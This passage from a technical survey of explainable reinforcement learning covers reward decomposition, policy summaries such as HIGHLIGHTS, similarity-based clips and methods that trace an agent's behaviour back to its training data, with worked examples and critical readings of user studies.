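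| Action | Goal | Danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +5 | −3 | +2 |
| Right | +8 | −9 | −1 |
| Left minus right | −3 | +6 | +3 |

The agent goes left because left is better for avoiding danger, although right is better for reaching the goal. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the subtraction in the bottom row a *reward difference explanation*. With a dozen reward types, that row becomes hard to read. A *minimal sufficient explanation* shortens it to the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the advantage in avoiding danger is enough, since 6 is more than 3.

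A network can learn the separate values with one output "head" per reward type and shared lower layers. According to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), researchers first used this design to speed up learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed it for explanation in 2019. The heads' forecasts must all be based on the same future actions. If each forecast were based on the agent next taking the best action for that head's reward type, the forecasts for a state offering the choice above would be +8 for the goal and −3 for danger. These add up to 5, although neither action is worth more than 2.

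The reward also has to be divided into parts. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model does this by reading the reward function's code, identifying its components and rewriting the code to return each one separately. The results usually appear as bar charts, which *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested on 124 people.

### Adding the split after training

A network with several heads must be built before training starts, and the operator of a working system may not want to rebuild it. In *CrystalBox*, Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024) leave the agent unchanged and train a second network to predict how much of each type of reward will follow an action. They run the finished agent in a simulator that replays recorded internet conditions, and add up the rewards of each type that follow each action. Some runs begin with an action the agent might not have chosen,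 so that the predictor also learns about alternatives.

One agent chooses the picture quality for each few seconds of a streamed video. Its reward rises with quality and falls when the quality changes or the video stalls. In two states with very similar histories, the agent chose medium quality in one and high quality in the other. LIME, a standard method for finding the most influential inputs, identified much the same inputs in both states, but the predicted rewards differed. They indicated that high quality would probably have caused stalling in the first state but not in the second.

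On recordings kept out of training, these predictions were closer to the simulated outcomes than estimates made by sampling past conditions, even for actions the agent hadn't taken. The predictions took less than 10 milliseconds, while sampling took 50 to 250. Patel and colleagues also tried training the predictor together with an agent, but this made either the predictor or the agent worse. Their approach suits systems that give an informative reward at every step. In chess or a maze, where the reward may come only at the end, the same training would be much noisier.

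### Videos against bars

Amitai and colleagues tested COViz against reward decomposition, using three driving agents with different rewards for changing lanes, going fast and keeping right. Participants saw four scenes per agent and judged which of two rewards the agent prioritised. In the first study each participant saw one type of explanation, and in the second each saw all three.

| Explanation | Correct, first study (115 people) | Correct, second study (49 people) |
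|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies, while COViz and the bars did not differ significantly. The combination always came last in the second study, so practice could have improved its results there, but the first study did not have this problem.

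The scores for the single explanations, 42% and 45%, are harder to interpret. Guessing between two rewards would be right half the time, which would make both scores worse than chance. But Amitai and colleagues describe them as better than random, so the questions may have offered more than two answers. In the second group, 57% ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last, even though the combination helped them most.

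### Splitting the value by time

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, divide a Q-value by when the agent expects each reward. In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down, which look like two versions of much the same thing. The forecasts for each step are very different:

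- Up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- Down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

Both routes yield 4 points before discounting, and the drone goes down because the coins arrive sooner.

To produce such a list, the network outputs one number for each of the next N steps and one for everything after that. It learns by shifting its own forecasts. What it expects five steps from now should equal, after discounting, what it will expect four steps ahead once it has taken the next step. If Q_i is the forecast for i steps ahead, the targets are

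$$Q_0(s,a)\leftarrow r,\qquad Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow \gamma\,Q_{i-1}(s',b)$$

where b is the next action with the highest total. The last output, for the distant future, collects whatever remains.

Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents to make these forecasts, using the original agents as teachers. The retrained agents scored about as well, for example 399 against 387 in Breakout. Strictly, though, the forecasts explain the retrained agents, not the originals. In the submarine game Seaquest, the researchers compared the forecasts for firing and doing nothing. Firing was forecast to bring a reward soon and doing nothing a similar one slightly later, after which the forecasts converged. This is probably because an agent made to wait fires a moment later, another case of the policy undoing a forced action.

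*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) combines the splits by time and by reward type. For the lane-changing car with the exit three steps ahead, the discounted rewards are:

| Action and reward type | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake: speed | 2 | 1.8 | 1.62 | 5.42 |
| Overtake: exit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move right: speed | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
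| Move right: exit | 0 | 0 | 16.2 | 16.2 |

Overtaking is better for speed at every step, and a single entry, the exit at step 3, outweighs all of that.

### Experiential Explanations

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, turn this kind of comparison into sentences. While the agent trains, a separate network called an *influence predictor* learns from each source of reward:

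$$U_c(s,a)=|r_c|+\gamma\max_{a'}U_c(s',a')$$

The absolute value makes a penalty count as a strong influence, so U_c is high near a staircase that the agent must avoid. The agent never uses these networks. When a user proposes another action, a simulator plays out both routes, and the system averages each influence along each route. It then fills in a sentence, such as one saying that the way down passes dangerous blue obstacles and the way up feels safer.

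Unlike reward decomposition, this formula uses a maximum in a way that makes the danger predictor give the value for an agent that heads straight for the danger. The predictor therefore measures how close the danger is rather than how likely this agent is to run into it, so a route along a cliff edge scores high even if the agent never falls.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested the explanations on 81 people, who predicted which way an agent would go round a wall. The researchers chose the dangerous object after each person's first prediction, so that it was always wrong. Participants then saw one type of explanation, or none, and made two more predictions.

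| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential Explanation | 86% |
| Average Q-value of each route | 67% |
| Map of the agent's values | 63% |
| None | 55% |

Only the difference from no explanation was statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the new method, because participants had to learn which object was dangerous and the method's sentences named it. Participants who saw Q-values had to work it out themselves.

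To test faithfulness, the researchers subtracted the danger influence from the goal influence for each action and checked which action scored highest. This matched the agent's action 72% of the time, and 83% of the time when at least one influence was strong. In more than a quarter of cases, the predictors therefore scored another action higher than the one they were supposed to explain.

A second experiment used 15 influence predictors to explain an agent that digs for a diamond in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. One explanation might be that the agent fetched wood from a sparse forest because zombies roam the dense one. The predictors' combined values differed from the agent's own by an average of 3.13% over nine runs. The totals match well, but errors in separate predictors can cancel out, and all nine runs used the same agent and map.

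### A slightly different dose

The alternatives so far came from a short list such as left or right. An insulin dose can take any value, so there is no obvious second-best action to show. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, search for a sequence of doses that differs little from the original but leads to a better result. If a₀, a₁, … are the original doses and a′₀, a′₁, … the new ones, they minimise

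$$D=\sum_i\frac{|a_i-a'_i|}{|a_i|+\delta}\quad\text{subject to}\quad G'>G$$

G and G′ are the total rewards of the two sequences, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Doubling one dose carries a penalty of about 1.

In one example, an agent doses a simulated diabetes patient every three minutes for an hour and earns 12.8 points for keeping blood glucose in range. The best alternative sequence of doses earns 13.7 points, at a distance of 1.13 from the original. It follows a rule to inject 0.03 units whenever glucose falls below 100 mg/dL, because the method can hold some actions fixed while varying the rest.

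Dong and colleagues train a new policy that collects the usual rewards and receives a penalty proportional to D at the end of the sequence. One such policy can suggest changes for many recordings, without a new search for each recorded hour. In AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), Dong notes that a penalty for the whole sequence may give too little guidance when the task is long.

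The tests used only simulators. In the game Lunar Lander, the method found a better sequence for 81% of the test recordings. But rerunning the original policy without any search also produced a better sequence for 61%, so a higher score is weak evidence that the changed actions caused the improvement. A strict counterfactual keeps the chance events of the original run, whereas a rerun draws new ones. An earlier method by Tsirtsis and colleagues uses a causal model to account for this, but it works only with a fixed list of actions.

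Unlike the others, this explanation shows a doctor how the hour could have gone better, but not why the agent chose the doses it did.

### Best, worst and most probable futures

The outcome of a single action can also depend on luck. A simulated overtaking manoeuvre, for example, may end well only because the other drivers made room. In *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières, Cooper and Bannay (2023) keep the agent's policy fixed and present three scenarios: the best case, the worst case and the most probable. They prove that finding these exactly is computationally hard, so they approximate them. For the worst case, they treat the environment as a second agent and train it to minimise the first agent's reward. For the best case, they train it to maximise that reward. The most probable scenario follows the most likely transition at every step.

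They tested this on a frozen lake where the agent slips sideways two times out of three, and compared each scenario with 10,000 random runs. On the larger map, an average of 17% of the random runs were worse than the supposed worst case. Most of the approximations were perfect, but a few starting points raised the average. These were in a part of the lake that the agent had seldom explored, where a user most needs a warning.

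The label "most probable" can also mislead. Each direction of movement on the lake has a probability of one third, so a particular sequence of five has a probability of (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast. The hostile environment also served to test the agent. On a map where a careful agent could avoid every hole, the environment learned nothing, because the agent never took an action that could land it in one.

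### When the forecast is wrong

All these explanations depend on a prediction, which comes from the agent's own values, a simulator or a separately trained model. Reward bars break down the agent's Q-values, so they repeat any errors in them. If roadworks have closed the exit, the bars still include the exit bonus for moving right. An accurate simulator shows the car moving right and missing the exit, but not why the agent chose to move right. CrystalBox would have the same problem, because it learns from simulated outcomes rather than from the agent's values. Showing the agent's forecast beside the simulated outcome would reveal the agent's mistake.

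Estimates of what would have followed from the alternative action are usually less reliable than estimates for the action the agent took. A trained agent seldom takes actions to which it assigns low values, so it has less experience with which to correct those values. In simulators based on learned transition models, errors also build up over time. A model that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets a whole sequence of 20 steps right only 36% of the time.

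Even an accurate contrast may not be the best explanation. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) compared complete descriptions of a policy with contrastive ones, which describe how it differs from a familiar policy. The complete descriptions generally worked better when they were no longer than the contrastive ones, and no worse when they were longer. A contrast saves words, but the reader has to remember the familiar policy to understand it.

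## Showing selected examples of the agent's behaviour

A contrast between two actions explains only one decision. Someone choosing between two driving agents, or deciding whether to let one drive at all, needs to know how an agent behaves in general. Watching thousands of hours of driving would show this, but nobody has time for that, and most of it is uneventful. A *summary* shows a few short clips instead. Saulières counts 13 works that summarise a policy by sequences of states and actions, and eight more that pick out single critical states.

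In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) compare summarising an agent's behaviour to the work of sports scouts, who make videos of players' best moments. They want the summary to include the agent's failures as well.

### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

A moment is worth showing if a wrong action there would cost the agent a lot. HIGHLIGHTS measures this by the gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values:

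$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose the car is near its exit, and its Q-values are 10 for moving right, 9 for keeping its lane and 2 for moving left. The score is 10 − 2 = 8. On an empty stretch of road the values might be 10, 10 and 9, which gives a score of 1. If there is room for only one of these moments, the algorithm keeps the one near the exit.

With the settings that Amir and Amir used, it works like this:

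1. Run the agent in a simulator and keep the latest 40 states and actions in memory.
2. Calculate I(s) at every step.
3. Give s a place in the summary if the summary has fewer than five clips, or if s scores higher than the lowest-scoring clip, which then drops out.
4. Let the agent continue for ten more steps and save the 40 states in memory as the clip. It contains 29 states before s, s itself and ten after it.
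5. Wait until 50 steps after s before considering another state, so that clips don't overlap.
6. Stop after 50 runs.

The viewer sees 200 states in total. The waiting period can make the summary worse, because a state that scores 3 can enter while the summary is half empty and block one that scores 8 twenty steps later.

The most important moments in a task may also look much alike, in which case the viewer sees five versions of one scene. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV deals with this by comparing each new state only with the most similar one already in the summary. For example, a full summary might include a scene behind a lorry that scores 8 and a merging scene that has the lowest score, 3. If a second lorry scene then scores 7, the basic algorithm replaces the merging scene with it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the two lorry scenes instead and keeps the summary as it is, because 7 is less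 than 8.

### Choosing a Pacman player in 2018

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Pacman agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

In the first experiment, 40 people saw summaries made by HIGHLIGHTS, by picking clips at random, or by taking the first clips of the agent's play. The odds of choosing the better agent were about 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with the opening clips. The opening clips misled people about the easiest pair of agents, probably because the best agent took more risks early on. HIGHLIGHTS was significantly better than random clips for only one of the three pairs, but for all three when Amir and Amir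 pooled the data from both experiments.

The second experiment, with 48 people, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It did better than the basic version on the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games. Participants often explained their choice by citing a clip in which ghosts caught the weaker agent.

People's confidence did not track their accuracy. For one pair in the first experiment, they chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it left out.

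### When the worst action means nothing

The score of 8 near the exit comes entirely from the value of moving left, which the agent would never do. That is a problem in games with many actions. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to deep networks that play Pacman with nine joystick actions. Some of these actions overlap, such as "left" and "up-left", and two of the three agents were clearly biased against certain actions. An agent's value for an action it has hardly tried can be arbitrarily low, so the gap between the best and worst actions stops being informative. The paper instead used the gap between the best and second-best actions.

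By that measure, the two motorway moments score 1 and 0 instead of 8 and 1. The new measure can also miss important moments. If "left" and "up-left" are equally good and every other action is fatal, the gap is zero even though the choice is critical.

The adapted version picked five clips from a recording of 10,000 steps. About half of the 133 participants saw clips with added highlighting. The rest saw plain clips, chosen either by the algorithm or at random. In three choices between agents, people who saw the algorithm's clips were right 2.1 times on average, compared with 1.63 for people who saw random clips and 1.5 expected from guessing. They were also better at naming the objects that mattered to each agent's strategy.

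Other methods choose the states from which a learner could best reconstruct the whole policy. In the earlier studies that Huber and colleagues review, these summaries helped people predict an agent's actions when the method's model of the learner matched how people generalise, but people seem to generalise differently in different settings.

### Finding a similar moment

Five highlights may not include a situation like the one puzzling the user now. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) describes a *dataset similarity explanation*, which finds a similar situation in a store of past play and shows what the agent did next.

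Let ô be the present observation and o₁, o₂, … the stored ones. An encoder E turns each into a vector, and the method picks the stored observation at the smallest distance:

$$i^*=\arg\min_i \lVert E(o_i)-E(\hat{o})\rVert_2$$

Suppose the current screen is converted to (2, 3) and two stored screens to (2, 4) and (5, 7). The distances are 1 and 5, so the method plays the recording that follows the closer match, (2, 4). Towers used a store of 60,000 observations and actions from Atari games and showed two five-second clips, because the same situation can lead to different outcomes by chance. The search for the second clip skips the stored observations around the first match so that the clips do not overlap.

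Which screens count as similar depends on E. Towers fed each screen to the agent's network, took the activity of a hidden layer and compressed it in two stages, the second using t-SNE, a technique for plotting complicated data. The comparison therefore reflects how the agent's network represents the screens rather than how they look to a person, and it requires access to the network. Towers later switched to an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and restore data, which can also work from the screens alone.

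The method assumes that an agent behaves similarly in similar situations. This is usually reasonable, but a small change can flip an agent's action, which is why counterfactual states exist. The algorithm doesn't check that the stored clip begins with the action the user asked about. It also returns the nearest match however distant that is, so a user asking about a car that faces roadworks for the first time might get a clip of a smooth exit from an ordinary day. Showing the distance along with the clip would at least warn the user when the match is poor.

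In a survey of 26 students, the clips scored 3.5 out of 5 on average for qualities such as detail and satisfaction, against 2.5 for two kinds of saliency map. Towers also made clips of *skills*, recurring sequences of actions with a common purpose, and added a written description of each skill. These got the highest rating, 4.0. Yet when Towers examined the skills that the algorithm had found in the game Breakout, some lasted a single action and others several hundred, and most had no distinctive pattern. The ratings therefore prove little, and Towers acknowledges that the survey measured only preference. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether 100 people could work out an agent's goal. With similar-case clips, they were right 53% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

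### Ranking whole runs

A clip shows a moment, but a user may want to know why the agent took a whole route. Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, score complete runs. They start from the HIGHLIGHTS gap, here written ΔQ(s), weight it by how close the agent seems to be to its goal, and average over the run τ:

$$I_\tau=\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{s\in\tau}\Delta Q(s)\,\left|\frac{V(s)}{V(s_{\text{final}})}\right|$$

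A gap of 8 counts as 1.6 when V(s), the return expected from state s, is 20% of its final value, and as 7.2 when V(s) is 90% of its final value. The method picks the run with the best outcome from the top-ranked runs. It then forces a different action at each state in that run, much as COViz does, to show how the alternatives would have turned out.

The runs, both good and bad, came from agents at all stages of training. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the five top-ranked runs averaged 207 points and 319 steps. The runs ranked highest by the gap alone averaged 117 points, and all hit the limit of 1,000 steps. A craft that hovers without landing may constantly be one bad move from a crash, which would explain why ranking by the gap alone favours such runs. In Acrobot, where a jointed arm has to swing itself up, the two rankings differed little, with averages of 68.8 and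 70.0 steps. The agent loses a point for each step there, so values are negative and the weight is probably largest far from the goal, which is the opposite of what was intended.

Every forced alternative to the best Acrobot run took longer, and those to the best LunarLander run earned less. Clifford and colleagues take this as a clear answer to "why this path and not another?". But the tests mostly show that the score finds successful runs, which sorting by reward would do more directly. Summaries made this way show what an agent can do at its best rather than what it usually does. Clifford and colleagues ran no user study, and they note that the ranking is less informative for a fully trained agent, whose runs are nearly all alike.

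### Behaviours that serve different goals

Some agents pursue several objectives at once and accept a *preference*, such as equal weight for speed and for saving energy. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, try to find out which of such an agent's behaviours serve which objective. Their method has five steps:

1. Record the agent at one preference setting. They used 25 runs of up to 500 steps, with 5% random actions for variety.
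2. Cut the runs into overlapping pieces of 20 steps and turn each piece into a vector.
3. Group similar pieces with k-means.
4. Train a copy of the agent on all the pieces, then further copies that each leave out one group.
5. Compare what the copies earn on each objective.

If ΔR₁ and ΔR₂ are the fractions by which the two returns fall when a group is missing, and w₁ and w₂ are the preference weights, the group's score is

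$$\mathrm{RAS}=|w_1\Delta R_1-w_2\Delta R_2|$$

The score is high when leaving out a group helps one objective and hurts the other. If leaving it out hurts both, the copy may simply have had too little data to learn from.

HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, gave the clearest results. With equal weights, they were:

| Left out | Speed return | Energy-saving return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,781 | 2,129 |
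| Short, slow hops | 2,387 (+34%) | 1,813 (−15%) |
| Long strides, group A | 2,206 (+24%) | 2,004 (−6%) |
| Long strides, group B | 1,273 (−29%) | 2,360 (+11%) |

For the hops, the score is |0.5 × (−0.340) − 0.5 × 0.148| = 0.244. The published figure is 0.488, apparently because it omits the weights, but the order of the groups is the same. Rajapakse and colleagues watched the pieces nearest the centre of each group and concluded that the hops save energy but reduce speed. The numbers for the hops and for group B fit that interpretation. Group A fits less well, because leaving out its long, fast strides made the copy faster. Perhaps those strides were slower than the ones in group B, but a viewer would not have guessed the result from the clips.

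In Ant, a four-legged robot earns rewards for distance in two directions. With equal weight on each, leaving out one group cut both returns by 13% to 14%. The clips showed the robot moving quickly along the diagonal, which serves both objectives, so they helped to rule out poor data as the cause. In Swimmer, leaving out one group cut the speed return by 68% and raised the energy-saving return by about 4%. In HalfCheetah, with three quarters of the weight on speed, leaving out any one group made a difference of no more than 5%.

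These results describe copies, which don't always match the original. At equal weights, the Swimmer copy trained on everything earned 100 for speed, while the original agent earned 130. That difference is nearly as large as some of the effects of leaving out a group. Each group also requires training another copy, and different ways of encoding or grouping the pieces could give different behaviours. Because TREX removes recordings of a finished agent, it doesn't identify the experience from which the agent originally learned to hop.

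### What the selection leaves out

The HIGHLIGHTS score is high when some of the agent's available actions are worth much more than others. Suppose the car overtakes a long line of lorries, gets boxed in and misses the exit. Once the exit is out of reach, every action is worth about the same and the score drops to nearly zero. The summary may show the last moment when the car could have squeezed in but omit the decision to overtake, because that came more than 29 steps earlier and falls outside the clip.

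A worse omission occurs when the agent doesn't recognise a danger. If its Q-values on an icy bend are 10, 10 and 9, the bend scores 1 and is left out of the summary, even if one of those actions would send the car off the road. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may overlook states people would consider important, and suggest combining the judgements of several agents. That would not help if all of them missed the danger.

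Rare failures may never be recorded. If an agent crashes in one run out of 1,000, the chance that 50 runs include a crash is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 runs. Searching for failures can work better than waiting for them. Saulières mentions work by Kazak and colleagues that uses formal verification, which mathematically checks a network against a stated requirement, and shows the user a state that violates the requirement.

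If the recordings do include a crash, the summary can exaggerate how often the agent crashes. One crash in 1,000 runs may fill one of five clips, and a viewer who takes the clips as typical will think the agent crashes a fifth of the time. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is.

Viewers also attribute motives to the agent. One participant in the study by Huber and colleagues wrote, "Pacman wanted those ghosts!" The clips show where Pacman went, and chasing ghosts is only one possible reason for going there. Huber and colleagues point out that nobody can yet establish an agent's actual reasoning, so they scored such answers by comparing them with the rewards used in training.

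Towers and colleagues included an agent trained to lose a life as quickly as possible. Of 100 answers based on similar-case clips, 45 identified this goal, 28 said the agent was seeking energy pills and ghosts, and 21 said it was trying to survive. An agent running at a ghost to die can look much like one trying to eat it.

More clips of the same kind don't solve this. If every clip shows a lorry near an exit, the viewer still can't tell which of the two makes the car move right. A scene with a lorry and no exit would show which it is, but an algorithm that selects high-stakes scenes doesn't choose them to separate possible causes. The user would have to ask for that scene or set it up in a simulator.

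## Tracing behaviour to the experience that taught it

When the car moves to the right behind a lorry, a similarity search can find a past drive in which it did the same. But that drive may not have taught the car anything, because it may already have learned to move to the right by then, perhaps from a very different drive in which it overtook on an empty road and missed the exit. Finding the experience that caused a behaviour requires asking what the agent would have learned without that experience.

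### Leave-one-out influence

The *leave-one-out influence* of a training item z is the difference its presence in training makes to an output:

$$I(z)=f(\theta_{D})-f(\theta_{D\setminus z})$$

D is the training data, D∖z is the same data without the example z, and θ is the network's weights after training on either set. The output f might be the probability that the car moves right in a particular state. If that probability is 90% after training on 10,000 drives and 84% after training without one of them, that drive's influence is 6 percentage points.

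Calculating this for every drive takes 10,000 extra training runs, and the results can still mislead. Suppose 50 drives contain the same lesson about the exit. Removing one leaves 49, so each has an influence near zero, although together they account for the behaviour. Training also involves chance. A second run on the same data might give 86% instead of 90%, so a difference of 6 points means little unless it recurs over several runs.

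For an agent, researchers also have to decide what counts as an item. They typically work with trajectories instead of single steps because an agent's steps depend on one another, as Rajapakse and colleagues point out.

### Removing groups of trajectories

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, study agents that learn *offline*, from a fixed store of recordings. Ideally, they would find the smallest set of trajectories whose absence from training changes the agent's action in a given state. Trying every set is feasible only for tiny problems, so they remove whole groups:

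1. A sequence model, a network that processes a trajectory step by step, turns each state, action and reward into a vector. The average of these vectors represents the trajectory.
2. A version of k-means that chooses the number of groups itself sorts the trajectories.
3. Adding up the trajectory vectors and rescaling the total gives a summary of a whole data set. Deshmukh and colleagues compare the summaries with and without each group to measure how much each removal changes the data.
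4. They train a new agent without each group, keeping the algorithm, starting weights and settings the same.
5. In the state of interest, they look for the new agents whose actions differ most from the original agent's. If several tie, they pick the one whose training data changed least, and attribute the action to the group missing from its data.

Suppose the car moves right. An agent trained without group A overtakes instead, as does one trained without group B, but one trained without group C still moves right. If removing A changes the data by 0.4 and removing B by 0.1, the method attributes the move to B.

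The clearest results came from a small grid world with 60 trajectories in ten groups. Removing a group changed the agent's action in 2% to 14% of states, and all the attributions went to three groups. In one cell, the agent's move to the right was traced back to three trajectories, only one of which passed through that cell. This is plausible because an agent learns the value of an early move from what it knows about later states. A search for similar moments would miss such distant influences.

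The results for the submarine game Seaquest are much harder to interpret. The retrained agent chose a different action in 90% to 94% of states, whichever of the eight groups was removed. Seaquest has 18 joystick actions, so two agents choosing at random would disagree 94% of the time. Because every removal changed nearly every action, a changed action is poor evidence that the agent learned the original one from the removed group. The two groups whose removal changed the data least received 57% of the attributions, which suggests that many attributions came from the tie-breaking rule. Removing random sets of the same size would show how much of the disagreement comes from retraining on altered data of any kind.

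Deshmukh and colleagues also asked ten people who knew the grid world to choose the trajectory that best explained an action. In 70% of cases, they chose one that the method had also picked. The researchers attribute the other 30% to people failing to identify the real influences. But the study measures only agreement between people and the method, and either could be wrong.

Two teams repeated the work in 2024. Only the grid-world code was available, so they wrote the rest themselves. In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tested four claims in five environments and found partial support for three: that agents trained on less data expect lower returns, that the trajectories in a group share recognisable patterns, and that distant trajectories influence decisions. The original Seaquest results contained exceptions to the first claim, since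 the expected return rose from 86.0 to 87.3 and 89.2 when two of the groups were missing.

The fourth claim was that people correctly identify the trajectories behind a decision. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could not support it, because the original experiments were too limited. *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"* (Feng, Bot and colleagues, 2024) was more positive about the method as a whole, but its human study suggests that the method's explanations are harder to interpret in more complex environments.

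### Shorter pieces of behaviour

A single game of Seaquest includes diving, shooting and surfacing for oxygen, so attributing a decision to shoot to a whole game explains little. Deshmukh and colleagues cut these games into pieces of 30 steps, but a fixed length can split one behaviour or join two. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) sets the boundaries according to what the agent is doing.

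A network learns to convert each step, together with the steps before it, into one of a limited set of codes from which it can predict the following states. The method uses 16 codes for a small grid world and 128 for Seaquest. It then links the codes into a graph and cuts the graph into groups, each meant to represent one behaviour. Links are meant to be stronger between codes that are similar or often follow each other, but the printed formula for link strength adds the distance between the two codes, which favours dissimilar ones.

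In Seaquest, this produced ten groups, including "filling oxygen" and "moving left". Three of the ten were labelled only as varied exploration.

Rishav and colleagues train an imitation model on each behaviour, then attribute each of the agent's actions to the behaviour whose model predicts the closest action. If the car turns the wheel by 0.8, and the models for "leaving the motorway" and "overtaking" predict 0.7 and −0.5, they attribute the action to leaving the motorway. They report high accuracy but give examples instead of numbers.

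This method uses finer segments but again relies on resemblance. It never retrains the agent with a behaviour left out, so a match doesn't establish that the agent learned the action from those segments.

### When the agent collects its own data

Removal is harder to interpret when an agent learns *online*, by acting and collecting its own data. Suppose that on its fifth run the car took the exit by chance and earned 20 points. It then tried the right lane more often and collected dozens more runs that ended at the exit. Deleting only the fifth run from the log and training on the rest underestimates its effect, because many of those later runs would never have happened without it.

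*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) separates two ways to measure how one experience affects a learner. *Replay* cancels the learning from that experience and trains the learner on the same later data. *Recollection* also cancels it, but then lets the changed learner collect new data. With a fixed data set, both give the same answer. For an online learner, Rege proves that the two answers can have opposite signs.

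A simplified version of the example in Rege's proof has two buttons, A and B, that always give a reward. The learner starts with a 25% chance of pressing A. It presses A, gets the reward, and raises that chance to 50%. It then presses a button once more and makes a second, larger update, with a step size of 2. The update rule divides each reward by the probability of the button pressed, so a reward from an unlikely button has a stronger effect. The table gives the final chance of pressing A.

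| Second press | With the first update | Without the first update |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed as A | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| Fixed as B | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| Chosen by the learner (average) | 50.0% | 26.7% |

If the learner chooses again after the first update, that update raises the final chance of pressing A by 23 percentage points, because it makes a second press of A twice as likely. Replay does not capture this effect because it keeps the second press fixed. With that press fixed, the first update slightly lowers the final chance of pressing A, whichever button comes second.

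For small changes in the weight given to an experience, Rege expresses the relation as

$$I_{\text{recollection}}=\mathbb{E}\big[I_{\text{replay}}\big]+\sum_c \dot{Q}(c)\,F(c)$$

Here c is one possible course of the rest of training, and F(c) is the outcome of interest at its end, such as the probability of pressing A. Q̇(c) is the rate at which the probability of c changes as the experience gets more weight. The first term is the average replay influence, and the second is the effect of collecting different data.

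Anyone who knows the update rule can calculate replay influence from a log. Recollection influence generally cannot be calculated, even with the result of every possible replay and the original probability of every possible future, because two environments can match on all of these and still respond differently to a changed learner.

There is an important exception. Suppose the learner affects future data only through its actions, and its update rule and action probabilities are known. One can then reweight the futures of the original learner by

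$$\Lambda=\prod_s \frac{\pi_{\text{changed}}(a_s\mid x_s)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(a_s\mid x_s)}$$

where x_s is the situation at step s and a_s is the action taken there. A future containing one action that the changed learner would choose with probability 0.25 instead of 0.5 counts half as much. This works only if the original learner had some chance of producing every future that the changed one could. The outcome of interest must also be calculable from the original data. The exception no longer applies if, for example, engineers inspect the half-trained car and choose its next roads in some unknown way.

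Even then, the result is about the probabilities of all possible futures, and one training run gives only one example. With a simulator and enough computing power, one can instead restart training from the point where the experience occurred, many times with the experience and many times without it.

Rege also describes compromises in which the data respond to the change for a limited number of rounds and then follow their original pattern. The error depends on how far the change spreads through later updates, how much it alters the data, and how much the possible outcomes differ. If learning steps are small and no action becomes nearly certain or nearly impossible, the gap between replay and recollection shrinks roughly with the square of the step size.

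### One round at a time

In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) study Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that alternates between collecting a batch of records and updating the policy on it. They measure only how each record contributed to the update in its own round. This avoids the problem of later data, because the batch is fixed within a round.

Their score for a record z is a sum over the update steps j that used it:

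$$I(z)=\sum_j \big\langle \nabla f(\theta_j),\ \nabla L(\theta_j,z)\big\rangle$$

The first gradient is the direction to move the weights to increase f, which is either the log-probability of a chosen action or a stand-in for the agent's return. The second is the direction in which training on z moves the weights. If the first is (2, 1), a record that moves the weights in the direction (1, 3) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 and supports the behaviour. A record that moves them in the direction (−1, 0) scores −2 and works against it.

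The records most harmful to the return tended to contain bad estimates of an action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. Hu and colleagues checked this in a simulated frozen-lake task by running many simulations from the same points. In many harmful records, the estimate had the wrong sign, so the agent was learning to repeat poor moves or avoid good ones.

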